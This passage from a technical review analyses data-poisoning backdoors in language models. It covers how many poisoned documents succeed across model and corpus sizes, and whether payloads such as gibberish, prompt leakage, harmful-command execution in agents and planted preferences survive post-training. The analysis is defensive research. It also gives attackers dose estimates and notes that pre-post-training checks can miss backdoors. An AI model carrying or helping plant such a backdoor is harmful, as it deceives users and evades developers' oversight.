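The inner sum is the loss for one context. It is smallest when the model's probabilities q(y|x) equal the corpus frequencies p(y|x). The factor p(x) makes a rare context count for less in the average, but multiplying the loss by a small positive number doesn't change which q(y|x) minimizes it. If a model could set its probabilities for each context independently, the best prediction in a rare context would not depend on how rare the context was.

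Now suppose the trigger never occurs in clean data. Every context that contains it then comes from a poisoned document, where the payload follows the trigger. More clean data lowers the probability of these contexts, p(x), but doesn't change the probability of what follows them, p(y|x). The ideal model therefore has the backdoor at any poisoning rate above zero, whether 0.0035% or 0.00016%.

By this argument alone, a single poisoned document would be enough, yet 100 failed. The reason is that real training takes a finite number of steps towards the ideal solution, and each poisoned document moves the model only part of the way. A toy model with one adjustable number, z, illustrates this. Let z be the log-odds that the payload follows the trigger, so that the payload's probability is P = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each poisoned document raises z by η(1 − P), where η is the step size. Clean documents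 don't contain the trigger, so they leave z unchanged. For small steps, the value of z after N poisoned documents satisfies

z + e^z = z₀ + e^(z₀) + ηN,

where z₀ is the starting value. The size of the corpus does not appear in the equation.

If the payload starts with a probability of one in a million and the step size η is 0.1, its probability is 2% after 100 poisoned documents, 90% after 250 and 97% after 500 (own arithmetic). The step size was picked to resemble the pretraining results, so the agreement is not evidence for the toy model. But the shape of the curve doesn't depend on that choice. The log-odds rise steadily from the first document, while the probability stays close to zero at first, then climbs over a short stretch and levels off. The perplexity curves of Souly and colleagues have the same shape. The toy model is too simple in other respects. For example, it implies that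 a 16-fold higher learning rate would cut the required number of documents 16-fold, but in GPT-3.5-turbo the number fell by a factor of 4.5.

### When the trigger also occurs in clean text

The argument changes if the trigger has natural occurrences, because ordinary text follows those. Suppose it occurs c times per token of clean text, so that T tokens contain cT natural occurrences, and suppose each of N poisoned documents contains it once. The poisoned share of trigger contexts is

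N / (N + cT).

An ideal model would produce the payload with this probability. The table shows what happens if the trigger occurs naturally once per billion tokens (my own arithmetic).

| Training tokens | Natural occurrences | Poisoned share with 250 documents | Documents needed for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 12 | 95% | about 110 |
| 260 billion | 260 | 49% | about 2,300 |
| 15 trillion | 15,000 | under 2% | 135,000 |

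The size of the corpus hardly matters as long as the poisoned documents greatly outnumber the trigger's natural occurrences in clean text. Once the natural occurrences dominate, keeping the same share of poisoned occurrences requires the number of poisoned documents to grow in proportion to the number of training tokens, so the attack needs a fixed poisoning rate. If the trigger occurs naturally once per billion tokens, an attack with 250 poisoned documents reaches equal numbers of poisoned and natural occurrences at 250 billion tokens. The same trigger could therefore seem to need a constant number of documents in small experiments and a constant rate in large ones. In the runs by Souly and colleagues, the trigger presumably occurred very rarely or never in clean text, in which case those runs could not have shown this change.

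The formula assumes that the model can't distinguish natural occurrences from poisoned ones. If the natural ones always appear in a distinctive kind of text, the model can learn to continue that text normally and still produce the payload elsewhere.

### What clean text still teaches about the trigger

A neural network uses the same parameters for every context, so training on text without the trigger still affects how the model responds to the trigger. Training on billions of tokens gives a model a strong tendency to continue fluent text with more fluent text, as text usually does, even after an odd string. The poisoned documents have to overcome that tendency, and later training on clean text can partly undo their effect.

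In the toy model, this expectation is the starting value z₀. Suppose more clean data makes the model more confident, so the payload's starting probability falls in inverse proportion to the size of the corpus. A corpus 22 times larger would then lower z₀ by about 3 and raise the number of poisoned documents needed for a 50% chance of the payload from about 148 to 179 (own arithmetic). Both numbers lie between the 100 documents that failed and the 250 that worked. More clean data could therefore raise the number of poisoned documents needed, but much more slowly than the corpus grows.

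A model also has a limited number of parameters, and a rare rule has to compete for them. Huang and colleagues analyse this in a simplified model where several regression tasks share one layer, which can hold only as many features as its width. They define a feature's utility as the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces the task's error, and prove that a fully trained layer keeps the features with the highest utility. The layer therefore keeps a rare feature only if its utility exceeds that of the lowest-utility common feature it would displace.

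Like the minimum share that Gu and colleagues found for biographies, this cut-off is lower in larger models and makes the poisoning rate matter even with unlimited training. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, a corpus ten times larger cuts the backdoor's frequency, and so its utility, to a tenth. In a model of fixed size, the backdoor would eventually fall below the cut-off as the corpus grows. The conditional-distribution argument instead predicts that extra clean data makes little difference, even if the model stays the same size.

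The runs on half and double the usual data support the conditional-distribution argument, but they cover only a fourfold range of data. The backdoor's utility might also be far above the cut-off. A gibberish backdoor could have high utility for its frequency, because predicting that gibberish is about to start lets a model avoid a very large error.

Huang and colleagues also prove that training on common tasks changes the shared layer only to the extent that the layer still makes errors on those tasks. A wide layer makes few such errors, so it can retain some of what it learned about a rare task until more examples arrive. In their simulations, narrow models lost this learning during gaps of 1,280 training steps, while wide models retained more of it and added to it with later examples.

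An older experiment on models that learn from images and captions shows how adding clean data can weaken an attack that has barely enough poisoned examples. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. An attack with 75 worked in datasets of up to a million examples but was weaker at 2 and 3 million. The results for 300 don't establish that a fixed number is enough, because even in the largest dataset they made up 0.01% of the data, more than the 0.0075% at which 75 still worked (own arithmetic). A minimum poisoning rate could therefore explain all of these results.

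### How many exposures a rare fact needs

Research on memorisation suggests roughly how many exposures a model needs to learn something rare. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) inserted biographies into natural training text and found that models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and that recall rose between about 10 and 100 exposures. Models trained with numbers stored in 4 bits needed more exposures than models trained at the usual 16 bits, so the number of examples needed can also depend on numerical precision.

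The number of copies a model needs also depends on how learning is measured. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters had a lower loss on Wikipedia passages it had seen 4 times, but a test of exact reproduction showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. For personal details, accuracy was almost perfect at 16 copies if the attacker already knew the rest of the person's biography, but much lower if the attacker knew only the name. *LMEnt* (2025) uses a lenient standard, counting a fact as learned if the model answers at least one question about it correctly, and reports that a model with 1 billion parameters learned 8% of the facts that occurred only 1 to 10 times in its training data.

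These numbers are mostly below the 100 to 250 documents needed for a gibberish backdoor. One likely reason is that memorisation tests usually prompt the model with text it has seen before, while a backdoor must work after new text and produce gibberish where the model would otherwise strongly predict fluent prose. Poisoned documents also differ from one another, so the model has to learn what they share. Models can do this. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on paraphrased biographies could still recall the facts. With many repetitions, their larger model did better on name-only questions after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies.

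Larger models need fewer exposures to recall text verbatim. Xu and colleagues found that substantial recall took about 64 exposures at 1 billion parameters, 32 at 3 billion and 16 at 8 billion. They extrapolate to 2 or 3 exposures at 70 billion, although a power law fitted to their figures gives about 4 (own arithmetic).

Backdoors probably don't follow this trend. If they did, the 13B model would need just over an eighth as many poisoned documents as the 600M model when trained on the same data. The number needed fell by a factor of 2.5 at most, so for the trend to hold, the larger model's extra clean data must have raised it at least threefold. If clean data had that strong an effect, four times as much of it would raise the number needed by about two-thirds (own arithmetic), but the overlapping curves in the runs with 500 poisoned documents show no such shift.

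A model's ability to memorise may improve during training. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some much more frequent than others. Because the bits were random, a model couldn't predict them by learning language better. The models generally memorised the rarer sequences later, but needed fewer presentations to do so. In the 12-layer models, a sequence ten times rarer needed about a fifth as many presentations (calculated here from the fitted exponent of 0.7).

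To check that earlier practice was responsible, they replaced all the sequences partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after training on them once. They call this meta-memorization and attribute it partly to attention heads that learn to pass on the identity of any sequence, while other layers store the particular sequences.

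If the same happened with backdoors, longer training would make each later poisoned document more effective, which could offset dilution even without a larger model. But Souly and colleagues found no such gain between Pythia checkpoints, and Chang and colleagues found none for facts in OLMo. The earliest checkpoints in both experiments had already trained on tens of billions of tokens or more, so most of the improvement may have come before then. The improvement also eventually stopped in the random-sequence experiments, though later in larger models.

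### Theories that predict a count or a rate

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one poisoned example can be enough in some simple models. The clearest case is a linear classifier whose clean data have no component in the direction of the poisoned example. Let a be the classifier's weight in that direction, r the size of the poisoned example, and C a constant that sets how heavily training penalises errors. The part of the training objective that depends on a is

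½a² + C · max(0, 1 − ar).

Clean examples add nothing to this expression, however many there are. If r is at least 1/√C, the minimum is at a = 1/r, and the classifier gives the poisoned example the attacker's label with the full margin (own derivation). This case corresponds, in a linear model, to a trigger that never occurs in clean text.

Their general theorem also allows clean examples that point partly in the same direction. The poisoned example must then satisfy

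r > ½ · [nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)],

where n is the number of training examples, R the largest size a clean example can have, and τ a limit on the overlap in direction. With no overlap, this reduces to r > 1/√C. With any fixed overlap, the required size eventually grows in proportion to n, just as natural occurrences of a trigger make the required number of documents grow with the corpus. Enlarging a numerical example is easy on paper, but a text document has no equivalent of r that can grow without limit.

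Other theories disagree about whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) relates vulnerability to a model's spare capacity for memorising exceptions. As Peinemann and colleagues summarise it, the number of poisoned examples in its result for linear classifiers does not depend on the amount of clean data but grows with the number of input dimensions. If that carried over to language models, larger models would need more poisoned examples, but the pretraining runs show no sign of this. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), by contrast, names the poisoned fraction of the data as one of three factors that determine success, along with trigger size and model complexity.

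Peinemann and colleagues also review guarantees that weaken as the poisoning rate falls. If a model's average error on its training data is e and a share ρ of the data is poisoned, its error on the poisoned part can't exceed e/ρ, which grows as ρ shrinks. With an average error of 1% and a poisoning rate of 0.001%, this limit is 1,000 (own arithmetic), which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. An attack may still succeed when such a guarantee no longer holds.

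*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theory meant to explain why the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. The theory models a single artificial neuron that classifies random points, some of which an attacker has shifted by a distance α (the trigger strength) and relabelled. As the poisoning rate π falls, the α needed for the attack grows as π^(−1/2) if the neuron's features are fixed, but only as π^(−1/4) if the neuron can adapt them to the data (feature learning). Cutting the poisoning rate to a hundredth therefore requires a trigger about 3 times as strong with feature learning, compared with 10 times without it. Feature learning gave attackers the same advantage in neural networks trained on image datasets.

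This shows why networks that learn features may be easier to backdoor, but it doesn't predict a constant count. In the adaptive case, success depends on πα⁴, so an attacker who keeps the same trigger needs the same poisoning rate, and the number of poisoned examples must grow with the dataset. If the count stayed constant while the dataset grew 22-fold, the trigger would have to become about 2.2 times stronger (own arithmetic). The theory differs from the conditional-distribution argument because it assumes that the neuron is trained on the average over an infinite dataset, where poisoning can be measured only as a proportion, and that clean points vary randomly in the trigger's direction, so clean data provide evidence about that direction.

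### Damage to ordinary text follows the rate

A poisoned corpus can also make a model worse at ordinary text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on text that contained gibberish or language-switching poison. They compared each model with a clean one of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. They did not measure whether the backdoors worked. The increase Δ roughly followed

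Δ = K · ε^a,

where ε is the poisoning rate and K a constant. The exponent a was not a whole number, and both a and K changed with model size and training time.

That was unexpected, because they prove that smooth models should generally give an exponent of 2. A model with one parameter θ shows why. Suppose the clean loss is ½hθ², and poisoning at rate ε adds a small constant εg to the gradient. This shifts the minimum of the total loss by about εg/h, in proportion to the poisoning rate. The clean loss is flat at its own minimum, so this small shift raises it by only about ε²g²/(2h). Doubling the poisoning rate therefore quadruples the damage.

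Halder and colleagues get other exponents by dropping the smoothness assumption. They analyse a model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information and training limits the influence of extreme examples. A higher limit preserves more of this information but also lets the poison do more harm, so the best limit depends on the poisoning rate. For one typical distribution, the exponent is 1 if every parameter has ample data and one half if data per parameter are scarce.

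The scarce case, in which each parameter has only a handful of clean examples, resembles a backdoor. A single poisoned example can badly distort a parameter, and clean examples that concern other parameters don't correct it. The poisoning rate determines how many parameters are distorted, but not how badly. A trigger that never occurs in clean text is the extreme case, because there are no clean examples to outweigh the poisoned ones.

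In extending their work to language models, Halder and colleagues hypothesize that the exponent starts near 1 early in training, then falls towards 0 in smaller models and rises above 1 in larger ones. They used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do, and they caution that the power law may not hold at very low rates.

If it did hold, a developer who checks only the quality of ordinary text would be less likely to notice a backdoor made with a fixed number of documents as the corpus grew. With 250 poisoned documents, the damage to ordinary text would be 22 times smaller in the 13B model than in the 600M model if the exponent were 1, and about 470 times smaller if it were 2 (own arithmetic), even though the trigger worked in both. Seddik and Seddik prove that in their model the loss of clean accuracy shrinks with the square of the poisoning rate.

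## Harder behaviours and survival through post-training

At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach the model to produce gibberish. This is about the easiest payload an attacker could choose, because almost any run of random tokens counts as a success. Souly and colleagues describe payloads like this as a collapse in the model's output. Making a model answer in another language or carry out a particular action requires a more targeted change, and might take more poisoned data.

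Gibberish is also easier to measure during pretraining than obedience to harmful requests, because a base model tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text whether or not the trigger is present. Most people use models only after post-training, so a backdoor that post-training removes does them little harm, however few documents it took to plant.

Language switching is harder than gibberish, but researchers can still measure it in a base model. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English-French models whose developers planted two such backdoors during pretraining, one switching to French and the other to German. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 98% to 99% of the time in those with 8 and 24 billion. The share of poison differed between the models, so the improvement can't be attributed to size. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent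 Detour Through Language Models* (2026) later examined the 8-billion-parameter model and got inconsistent results with the German trigger, which it attributes to the small amount of German in the pretraining data. If that is right, a payload can depend on a skill the model learns from clean text, and more clean text that teaches the skill would help the attacker.

### Four payloads at five model sizes

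Zhang and colleagues were the first to systematically test whether pretraining poison survives post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. Each model received poison for only one payload. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training, using data on both helpfulness and safety.

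| Payload | Needs a trigger? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models, except at 604 million parameters |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

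An attack counted as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, so three of the four payloads persisted by a fairly low standard. The gibberish payload would have met a much higher one. Without the trigger, models poisoned to produce gibberish wrote text that was indistinguishable by perplexity from a clean model's.

Because gibberish worked best, Zhang and colleagues used it to look for the lowest effective poisoning rate. A rate of 0.01% did about as well as 0.1%, and the attack still clearly persisted at 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the last two rates amount to 1 million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues' runs failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000, so the two studies roughly agree on how much gibberish poison a model needs (own arithmetic). Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor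 before post-training and Zhang and colleagues measured it afterwards, so post-training doesn't seem to raise the requirement by much for this payload.

Only one of the four payloads showed a clear effect of model size. Larger models leaked more of their confidential prompts, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn malicious patterns more quickly. But the score measured how much of the prompt the model repeated, and larger models are presumably better at copying long passages exactly. Comparing each poisoned model with a clean one under the hand-written attack partly controls for copying ability, since that attack also relies on it.

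The size comparison has two other weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints, from seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training, which allows only one run of each setting at each size. Every model also trained on the same data, so the smallest had about 166 tokens per parameter and the largest only 14 (own arithmetic). Zhang and colleagues think this short training may partly explain why they found no clear pattern for the other payloads.

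### Why some payloads disappear

The model backdoored to obey harmful requests often responded to the trigger with incoherent text that hinted at an unsafe answer, where a clean model gave an ordinary reply. Zhang and colleagues think their models may have been too weak to learn something as complex as answering a harmful request coherently, and that a more capable model trained on enough poisoned data might learn it.

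Another possible reason is that a base model may already predict a harmful answer after a harmful request. The trigger would then hardly improve its predictions, so training would do little to link the trigger to harmful answers. The model learns to refuse only later, from data that never contains the trigger. By contrast, only the trigger helps a model predict that an ordinary conversation is about to turn into gibberish, so that link should be much stronger. This is a conjecture, but experimenters could test it by poisoning a corpus that already contains many refusals.

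Souly and colleagues tested post-training that directly opposes the payload. They took Pythia-6.9B models with the language-switching backdoor and treated German answers as a harmless stand-in for dangerous ones. They fine-tuned the models on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. This "simulated alignment" took 250 training steps and brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, whether or not the models had first gone through general instruction training.

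The same treatment weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo without removing it. With at least 100 of these examples, the ASR fell below 30%. However, Souly and colleagues planted that backdoor by fine-tuning, and they suspect that OpenAI's interface changes only a small number of weights, which might make a backdoor easier to undo.

This is a favourable test for the defender, because the clean examples taught the models not to answer in German. Safety training similarly teaches models not to give harmful answers, so the result is consistent with the failure of the jailbreak backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' models. Developers can't prepare such examples for a payload they haven't thought of. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess how likely backdoors are to survive realistic post-training.

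### A backdoor in a command-line agent

In the most demanding test so far, Hu and colleagues planted a harmful-command backdoor in command-line agents. All three model sizes used the Qwen3 architecture. In the main experiment, they poisoned 0.1% of each model's 100 billion training tokens, or about 500,000 documents by my calculation.

The clean post-training began with five passes of supervised fine-tuning over about 144,000 examples, roughly half of them about using a terminal. The models then went through preference training on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. These last two stages were light compared with the first, and neither changed the backdoor's success rate much. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the more effective trigger, for example, the rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference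 training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 test prompts on topics that the poisoned documents did not cover. The agent answered each prompt 32 times, and an answer counted as a success if it contained the harmful command. The table shows the results after all post-training for two triggers, one much more effective than the other. Each figure is the average of three models trained with different random seeds, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

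| Trigger | Model | Success per try | Success at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.6B | 0.7% (0.0 to 1.7) | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) |
| Stronger | 1.7B | 10.9% (1.5 to 25.7) | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) |
| Stronger | 4B | 50.9% (37.2 to 61.8) | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) |
| Weaker | 0.6B | 0.1% (0.0 to 0.2) | 2.1% (0.0 to 3.6) |
| Weaker | 1.7B | 0.4% (0.0 to 1.1) | 4.0% (0.3 to 9.4) |
| Weaker | 4B | 1.8% (0.2 to 4.0) | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) |

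The poison almost certainly caused this, because clean models that went through the same training never produced the command, with or without a trigger. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers. The poison also didn't noticeably affect ordinary ability. At 4 billion parameters, poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

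These figures are for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. With the other, the same amount of poison made the 4-billion-parameter models produce the command on 3.2% of prompts instead of 92.7%, and on almost none with the weaker trigger. For a payload like this, the number of poisoned documents means little without knowing the kind of document and the trigger.

A developer who tests a model only before post-training could easily miss a backdoor. At the end of pretraining, one of the three 4-billion-parameter models with the stronger trigger produced the command on only 1.3% of prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, all three produced it on more than 83%. The base model hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so the backdoor had little chance to appear until fine-tuning taught the model that format.

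### What 32 tries do to a success rate

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works makes a weak backdoor look stronger. If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^32.

If each prompt gets 32 independent tries, a backdoor that works on 1.8% of tries would work at least once on about 44% of prompts, and one that works on 10% of tries would do so on about 97% (own arithmetic). This measure also changes little once it is close to 100%. With the stronger trigger, the rate per try is about 70 times higher at 4 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion, but the rate over 32 tries is only 7 times higher.

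With the weaker trigger, though, the 4-billion-parameter models succeeded on 10.5% of prompts, compared with the 44% expected from the formula. Part of the difference comes from averaging three unequal models before applying the formula. Applying it to each model separately and then averaging gives about 37% (own arithmetic), still far above 10.5%.

The rest of the gap arises because the prompts differ. One of these models succeeded on 3.96% of tries, and at least once on 20.0% of prompts. On those prompts it succeeded on about a fifth of tries, or six out of 32 (own arithmetic), and it never succeeded on the rest. Whether this backdoor fires seems to depend heavily on the text around the trigger, and repeating the same request helps the attacker little if the wording is unfavourable.

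Hu and colleagues justify the measure by pointing out that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and with many users. But different users write different requests, so 32 tries at one request are a poor model of deployment. If each try used a new prompt drawn at random from the same set, a model with an average success rate of 1.8% per try would succeed at least once in 32 tries about 44% of the time, however unevenly the successes were spread over prompts (own derivation). The figure of 10.5% is therefore too low for an attacker who needs only one victim among many. For a single user who makes one request, the relevant figure is 1.8%.

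### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Every model in the table was trained on the same corpus with the same amount of poison, and success rose with model size for both triggers. For the stronger trigger, the lowest result at 4 billion parameters is above the highest at either smaller size, but the ranges for 0.6 and 1.7 billion overlap. The trend for the weaker trigger is less certain, because the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap and there is only a small gap between those for the smallest and largest models.

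Hu and colleagues state that success rose steadily with size in every configuration, which slightly overstates their results. With the weaker trigger and the less effective documents, success stayed close to zero at all three sizes. With the stronger trigger, the average success rates before post-training were 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2%, in order of size.

They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But the larger models may instead have learned the association better in the first place. The scores from before post-training can't distinguish these explanations, because the base models did so poorly in an unfamiliar format. Smaller models may also be worse at reproducing an exact command, even when they have learned what the trigger should do.

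Other evidence on persistence is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) also found that larger models kept more of the backdoor behaviour, though their backdoors were planted by fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that larger models kept less of its planted preference. It measured that preference before and after clean fine-tuning, so its comparison separates learning from persistence.

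With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the preference for the attacker's choice rose by 19 to 21 percentage points in base models of every size. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points of this increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. That is about 40% and 14% of the original increase, and only 4% remained in the model with 709 million parameters (own arithmetic). Yet the largest model had trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, because the corpora grew with the models while the poisoning rate stayed the same.

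The absence of a trigger may explain why this result differs from that of Hu and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains conversations in which an assistant compares things or gives advice, which may directly change how the model talks about brands. Fine-tuning may leave the response to a backdoor's trigger largely uncorrected if the trigger never appears in this data. If larger models learn more thoroughly from clean fine-tuning, they could lose a planted preference faster and still keep a backdoor. Nobody has tested this by planting both in the same models.

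### Does a harder payload need a constant number of documents?

If an attack needs the same number of documents as models and corpora grow, we should see this with the harmful command as well as with gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tested some smaller doses, each with a single seed, and gave each model its own Chinchilla-optimal corpus of 15, 40 or 100 billion tokens. The table shows the share of prompts for which the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries, measured after all post-training. The last column repeats the averages from the main experiment, in which every model had a corpus of 100 billion tokens.

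| Trigger | Model | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run | 13.1% |
| Stronger | 1.7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run | 51.9% |
| Stronger | 4B | 0.0% | not run | not run | 92.7% |
| Weaker | 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Weaker | 1.7B | 0.0% | not run | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| Weaker | 4B | not run | 1.4% | 0.8% | 10.5% |

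The runs with 250 documents failed even for the 4-billion-parameter model with the stronger trigger. The documents were short, but that can't fully explain the failure, because 2,500 of them contain more tokens than the 250 documents used to plant the gibberish backdoor, and the best run with 2,500 still reached only 1.4%. Planting the harmful command evidently takes far more poisoned data than planting gibberish.

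The three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents come closest to testing whether that number alone determines success, because it stayed the same while the models and corpora grew. The results were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. If the number of poisoned documents determined success, the results should have been similar, or should have risen with size if larger models learn more from each document.

The poisoning rate doesn't explain these results either. The 50,000 poisoned documents made up about 0.07% of the smallest corpus, 0.025% of the middle one and 0.01% of the largest. The smallest model had the highest poisoning rate but the lowest success rate, the opposite of what we would expect if only the poisoning rate mattered.

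The main experiment is evidence against explaining the peak at 1.7 billion parameters by a combination of model size and poisoning rate. If success rose with both, the 0.6-billion-parameter model might be too small and the 4-billion-parameter model's poison too diluted, so the 1.7-billion-parameter model could do best. But the 1.7-billion-parameter models there, which had four times the poisoning rate and ten times as many documents, should then have done even better. They averaged 4.0%, and the best of the three reached only 9.4%.

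Chance is the simplest explanation. In the main experiment, 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, a factor of about 30. With one run per size, three models can easily end up in the wrong order. The same problem affects the comparison of doses at 4 billion parameters, where 2,500 documents did better than 50,000. Hu and colleagues attribute this to noise from using a single seed. They also tested the same models with the trigger in a different place in the prompt, and the smaller dose again did better, at 1.7% against 0.4%. So the difference probably comes from how those two models happened to train, not from the choice of test.

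Using a single seed also affects how steep the drop from the full dose looks. Hu and colleagues started this comparison from a 4-billion-parameter model with a success rate of 20.0%, the highest of the three seeds; the lowest was 3.8%. Cutting the poison to a tenth appears to reduce success by a factor of 25 relative to the chosen seed, but the factor would be less than 5 relative to the lowest (own arithmetic).

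Even the small effects are probably real. The 4-billion-parameter models with 50,000 and 2,500 poisoned documents produced the command on 0.8% and 1.4% of prompts with the trigger, respectively (only about 8 and 14 out of 1,000), and on none of the same tasks without it. But some of the more heavily poisoned models produced the command by accident on up to 1.0% of prompts. Backdoors this weak are of little use for measuring how the required number of documents changes.

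There isn't yet a threshold document count to compare for this payload. With the weaker trigger, the attack wasn't reliable at any model size, even with 500,000 documents. With the stronger trigger, it became reliable at 4 billion parameters somewhere between 250 and 500,000 documents. The evidence can't show whether the threshold stays near the bottom of that range as the corpus grows or rises in proportion to the corpus.

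It does show that the number of poisoned documents alone doesn't determine success. With the same 500,000 documents in the same amount of data, the stronger trigger worked on nearly all prompts at 4 billion parameters and on about one in eight at 0.6 billion. If "reliable" means success on at least 80% of prompts in 32 tries, the largest model needs fewer than 500,000 documents and the other two, going by the averages, need more. For this payload, larger models appear to need fewer poisoned documents when the amount of data is fixed. The gibberish runs were compatible with such an effect but couldn't establish it.

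The harmful command is still simpler than some behaviours an attacker might want, because it is nearly the same text every time. Hu and colleagues did not test payloads that the model must adapt to its situation, such as a different subtle flaw in each program a coding agent edits. The secret response that Bouaziz and colleagues taught their small models was also fixed text.

More seeds would help most with the result at 1.7 billion parameters. Based on the reported training times, pretraining that model on 40 billion tokens takes about 280 GPU-hours, and pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion takes about 1,700 (own arithmetic). Hu and colleagues could have repeated the 1.7-billion-parameter run with 50,000 documents six times, using roughly the compute of one more run of the largest model, to find out whether 20.8% was typical or lucky.

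## What follows for models larger than those tested

The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Meta was already training models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly 60 times as many. Souly and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attacks become easier as models scale up, because a larger corpus gives attackers more places to plant text while the number of documents they need hardly changes.

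In practice, larger models will be at greater risk only if the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor grows more slowly than the corpus, larger corpora take in more hostile text, filters let enough of that text through, and the backdoor still works when people use the model. There is good evidence for the first condition in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The evidence for the other three is weaker, and no experiment has tested all four together.

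### How fast the threshold could grow

In the gibberish runs, the threshold lay between 100 and 250 documents at every model size. Suppose that it grows as D^g along a Chinchilla-optimal series, where D is the number of training tokens. The fastest growth that fits the results starts just above 100 documents at 12 billion tokens and reaches 250 at 260 billion, so

g < ln 2.5 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.30.

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 58 times the size of the 13B model's. If the same power law continued that far, the threshold would rise by a factor of at most 3.3, to about 840 documents. If the threshold instead grew in proportion to the corpus, it could reach about 14,400 (own arithmetic). Both figures apply only to the gibberish payload, measured before post-training. There is no such bound for the harmful-command backdoor, because nobody has found its threshold at more than one model size.

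The figure of 840 is an upper limit, and the best guess is lower. The overlapping training curves suggest slower growth, and under the log log formula from the Llama fine-tuning runs, a 58-fold increase in data would require only one or two more poisoned examples (own calculation).

The power law may not hold outside the measured range. The tested corpora span a factor of 22 in size, and the extrapolation covers another factor of 58. The threshold could start to grow faster within that extrapolated range, for example if the trigger also occurs in ordinary text and these occurrences begin to outnumber the poisoned ones.

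Even if the number of poisoned documents needed began to grow in proportion to the corpus immediately after the largest run, an attacker would need at most 14,400 documents for 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 8.9 million at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The attack would become impractical only if that number grew faster than the corpus or the attack stopped working for some other reason.

### What differs in the largest training runs

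A Chinchilla-optimal model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have about 750 billion parameters. In practice, developers train much smaller models on that many tokens, and the limit of 840 doesn't cover those models. If clean data dilutes the poison and model size compensates for it, the dilution would not be offset in a small model trained for very long.

The runs on half and double the usual data allow the bound to be extended. Suppose again that the threshold is proportional to D^γ / N^a, where N is the number of parameters. The table, calculated for this report, gives the highest threshold that any pair of exponents γ and a allows if attacks with 100 documents must fail and attacks with 250 must succeed in all eight combinations of model and corpus.

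| Model trained on 15 trillion tokens | Tokens per parameter | Highest threshold compatible with the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 750 billion parameters | 20 | about 840 documents |
| 70 billion parameters | about 210 | about 1,100 |
| 8 billion parameters | about 1,900 | about 3,200 |

The smallest model has the loosest limit. It has fewer parameters than the 13B model, but its ratio of tokens to parameters is almost a hundred times higher. The threshold would reach the limit of 3,200 only if it rose 2.5-fold with each fourfold increase in data, which the overlapping curves make unlikely. A single run with a small model and a very large corpus would still be more informative than another Chinchilla-optimal run at a slightly larger size.

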